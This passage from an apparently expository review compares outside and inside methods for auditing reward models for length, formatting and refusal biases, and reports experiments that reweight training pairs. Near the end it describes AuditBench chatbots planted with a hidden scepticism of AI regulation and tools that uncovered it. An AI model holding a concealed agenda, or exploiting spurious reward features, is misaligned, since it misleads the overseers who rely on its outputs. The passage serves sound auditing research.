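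Outside methods can also find biases in preference data without starting from a list of suspected ones. *UNMASK* (2026) searched automatically for features that separate chosen from rejected answers in RewardBench 2. It found length and formatting in one part of the benchmark and refusal phrases in another. In the part on factual accuracy, the labels were linked to Markdown headings. A reward model could learn or exploit these patterns, but the search used only the benchmark's labels and no reward model, so it didn't test whether any particular model had learned them.

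### Measuring a suspected bias and showing its cause

Once an auditor suspects a bias, an outside measure is usually easier to interpret. A word count means the same thing to everyone, and a regression can express the result in points per 100 words. Inside measures need checking against texts first. ArmoRM's "helpfulness" score, for example, matched people's ratings of helpfulness only loosely.

A probe needs labelled texts too, and an auditor could use the same labels to train an ordinary text classifier without access to the reward model. Unlike the classifier, the probe shows whether the reward model's activations contain the labelled information.

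An outside auditor tests whether a feature affects the score by rewriting the answer, while an inside auditor changes the model's activations. Anyone can read a rewrite and see what changed, but it often changes more than the auditor intended. RATE's second rewrite cancels only the unintended changes that both versions share. An inside auditor who subtracts a direction just before the final layer can calculate the exact effect on the score, but can't be sure what else the direction represents. The two methods tend to fail for different reasons, so a result that both support is more convincing than one confirmed twice by the same method.

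### Repairing a reward model

An outside audit can identify biases to repair. *RewardExplainer* found six likely biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data built from such findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general performance. The training required access to the models' weights, although finding the biases took only texts and scores.

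Fein and colleagues found that, on open-ended prompts, an inside repair that removed a length direction weakened the link between length and reward within each prompt, while an outside repair that fitted a curve to length and reward did not.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used an inside method to weight each training pair, then retrained the reward model. They used 74,508 of Skywork's public preference pairs and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They measured bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style on easy items, the wrong answer does on hard items, and the styles match on normal items.

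The method rests on susceptibilities, which estimate how the model's performance on a group of benchmark items would change if a training pair counted for more. It works as follows:

1. Train the reward model in the usual way.
2. Generate several hundred copies with slightly different weights that still fit the training pairs well.
3. For each copy, record the Bradley-Terry penalty on each training pair and on the easy, normal and hard items.
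4. Calculate how the penalties vary together across the copies.

The formula is

susceptibility = −covariance (benchmark penalty, pair's penalty − average training penalty)

Suppose there are only two copies. In the first, the penalty on one pair is 0.1 below the training average, and the penalty on hard items is 0.9. In the second, the penalty on that pair is 0.1 above the training average, and the penalty on hard items is 1.1. The covariance is 0.01, so the susceptibility is −0.01. The copy that does better on the pair also does better on hard items, so giving the pair more weight should lower the penalty on hard items.

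The researchers then calculated the smallest overall change in the pairs' weights that should improve performance on hard items and worsen it on easy ones. They aimed for worse performance on easy items because a reward model that relies on style gets some of them right for the wrong reason. A pair normally has a weight of 1. The new weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5% were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

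### How much of the bias is length?

Wang, Donoway and Murfet compared the new weights with simple text features. The strongest correlation, −0.228, was with the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected answers, so pairs with a longer chosen answer tended to get less weight. The correlation was −0.221 for character count and −0.131 for paragraph count. The correlations for lists and headings were weaker, and they almost disappeared among 17,029 pairs with answers of similar length.

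Squaring the correlation of −0.228 gives 0.05, so a straight-line relationship with length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. To test whether length alone would still be enough, the researchers trained another reward model with weights based only on the difference in word count. The table shows accuracy from a single run of each version.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
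|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| From susceptibilities | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| From length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only version did best on hard items, but the version with susceptibility weights was less biased. The original model did 46 points better on easy items than on hard ones. The susceptibility weights reduced that gap to 20 points, while the length-only version reversed it, doing 26 points worse on easy items than on hard ones. It had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with one for plain answers. Neither version became better at recognising the right answer when the styles matched.

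Reweighting training pairs by length was enough to reverse the bias that RM-Bench measures, so length, or something closely tied to it, seems to cause much of that bias. But length is a poor guide to which pairs should count for less. The longer answer may win in some pairs because it is padded, and in others because it explains more. A rule based on word count treats both kinds of pair the same, which may be why the length-only model lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2.

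The length-only weights were also a very blunt correction. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference went with a decrease of about 2.5 in a pair's weight, 19 times the decrease of about 0.13 with the susceptibility weights. However, the researchers left pairs with extreme length differences at a weight of 1. They acknowledge that they didn't tune the length-only version and that a different strength might work better.

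If the effects of the length-only correction grew in proportion to its strength, a version about 40% as strong would match the susceptibility method's gain on hard items. It would lose about 17 points on easy items and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for the susceptibility method. The inside method would still be ahead, but by much less than in the table. This is a rough estimate, and the effects may not be proportional, so only a new experiment could settle this.

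Across five runs, the susceptibility method raised accuracy on hard items by an average of 14.2 points. The gain was 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test.

The method also had a serious side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the easy versions of these questions, where the right answer is a long, helpful reply and the wrong one is a short refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

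The researchers used simple text features to trace much of this drop. They searched the training data for pairs in which the rejected answer contained a refusal phrase and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. The 2,112 matching pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining raised accuracy on those easy items to 83.0%, without reducing the overall gain on hard ones. Length explained about 60% of the low weights, and the rest was specific to pairs whose rejected answer contained a refusal.

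In another version, the researchers set separate targets for five kinds of question. This nearly eliminated the side effect and reduced the correlation between length and the weights to almost zero. But the gain on hard items fell to 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires retraining the reward model. *Patterning in Practice* compares this approach with SteerRM, which suppresses autoencoder features for Markdown while a reward model scores answers. SteerRM needs no retraining and improved accuracy on hard items by up to 13.2 points, though on different reward models.

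### Do the findings hold for new prompts and models?

An auditor who has the reward model can run it to score a new answer. Predicting the score is more useful before the answers exist, for example when a developer wants to know whether a repair will work on other kinds of prompts.

Both kinds of audit can fail here. A length preference can reverse from one subject to another, so an auditor who has a regression coefficient or a length direction from maths answers must recheck it before using it on another subject. The theory behind susceptibilities strictly applies only to small changes in the weights. *Patterning in Practice* made much larger changes, so the theory indicated which way to change the weights but couldn't reliably predict how much performance would change.

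The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B carried over well to related models. Using them to train reward models on other base models raised accuracy on hard items by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. One resource-intensive inside audit can therefore produce a list of weights for public data that other developers can reuse, at least within the same model family.

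### The best case for each approach

The best argument for outside audits is that other people can check them. If an auditor reports that triple spaces raise a score, anyone who can obtain scores, even from a closed model, can add the spaces to an answer and see whether its score rises. Outside audits also set a minimum standard for inside methods, which should do better than reading some high-scoring answers, guessing what they share, and editing other answers to test the guess.

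Inside methods don't always meet that standard. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that asking a language model to describe differences in how language models behave worked about as well as finding them with a sparse autoencoder. *AxBench* (2025) tested ways to control what language models write, and simple prompting beat every interpretability method. Neither result is about reward models, but both show why a comparison with a simple method is needed.

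A fixed list of text features can only confirm what someone thought to measure, and supporters of inside audits can object to text features on that ground. Automated searches such as *UNMASK* weaken the objection, though they still miss features that don't vary in the texts they examine. Sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation, because auditors won't notice a feature that never becomes active in their texts.

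A stronger argument for inside audits is that different mechanisms can produce the same scores. For instance, a high score for "freedom" could reflect either the base model's word probabilities or the associations in its activations, and each would need a different fix. An outside auditor could look for texts on which the two explanations predict different scores, but would have to think of both explanations first. An inside auditor can look for the mechanism directly, although a misleading feature name could lead them to the wrong one.

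### Combining the two

Internal features can help an auditor check a rewriting test. The auditor runs both versions of an answer through the reward model and lists the features whose strength changed. If a rewrite meant to remove hedging also activates a feature for lists, the auditor knows to check whether the layout changed too.

With a design such as SARM, where the score is an exact sum of features, the auditor can also work out how much each change contributed. Suppose the direct version scores 0.8 points higher than the hedged one. If the hedging feature accounts for 0.3 points, a list feature for 0.4 and other features for 0.1, then half of the apparent effect of hedging comes from an accidental change in layout. The auditor can then correct the rewrite and score it again. In an ordinary reward model, the autoencoder doesn't capture everything, so part of the gap may remain unexplained.

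This check could have helped with the vague rewrites in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog", where the layout may have changed along with the vagueness. The check still depends on the features' names, so the auditor has to read the two texts wherever a feature changes unexpectedly.

Inside tools can also suggest what to test from the outside. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that a chatbot recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the chatbot. In *AuditBench*, one group of chatbots was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding an autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, raised the number to 8, but an outside tool that supplied varied openings for the chatbot's answers raised it to 15. An auditor who has both kinds of access should therefore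 start with the outside tools that are easy to run.
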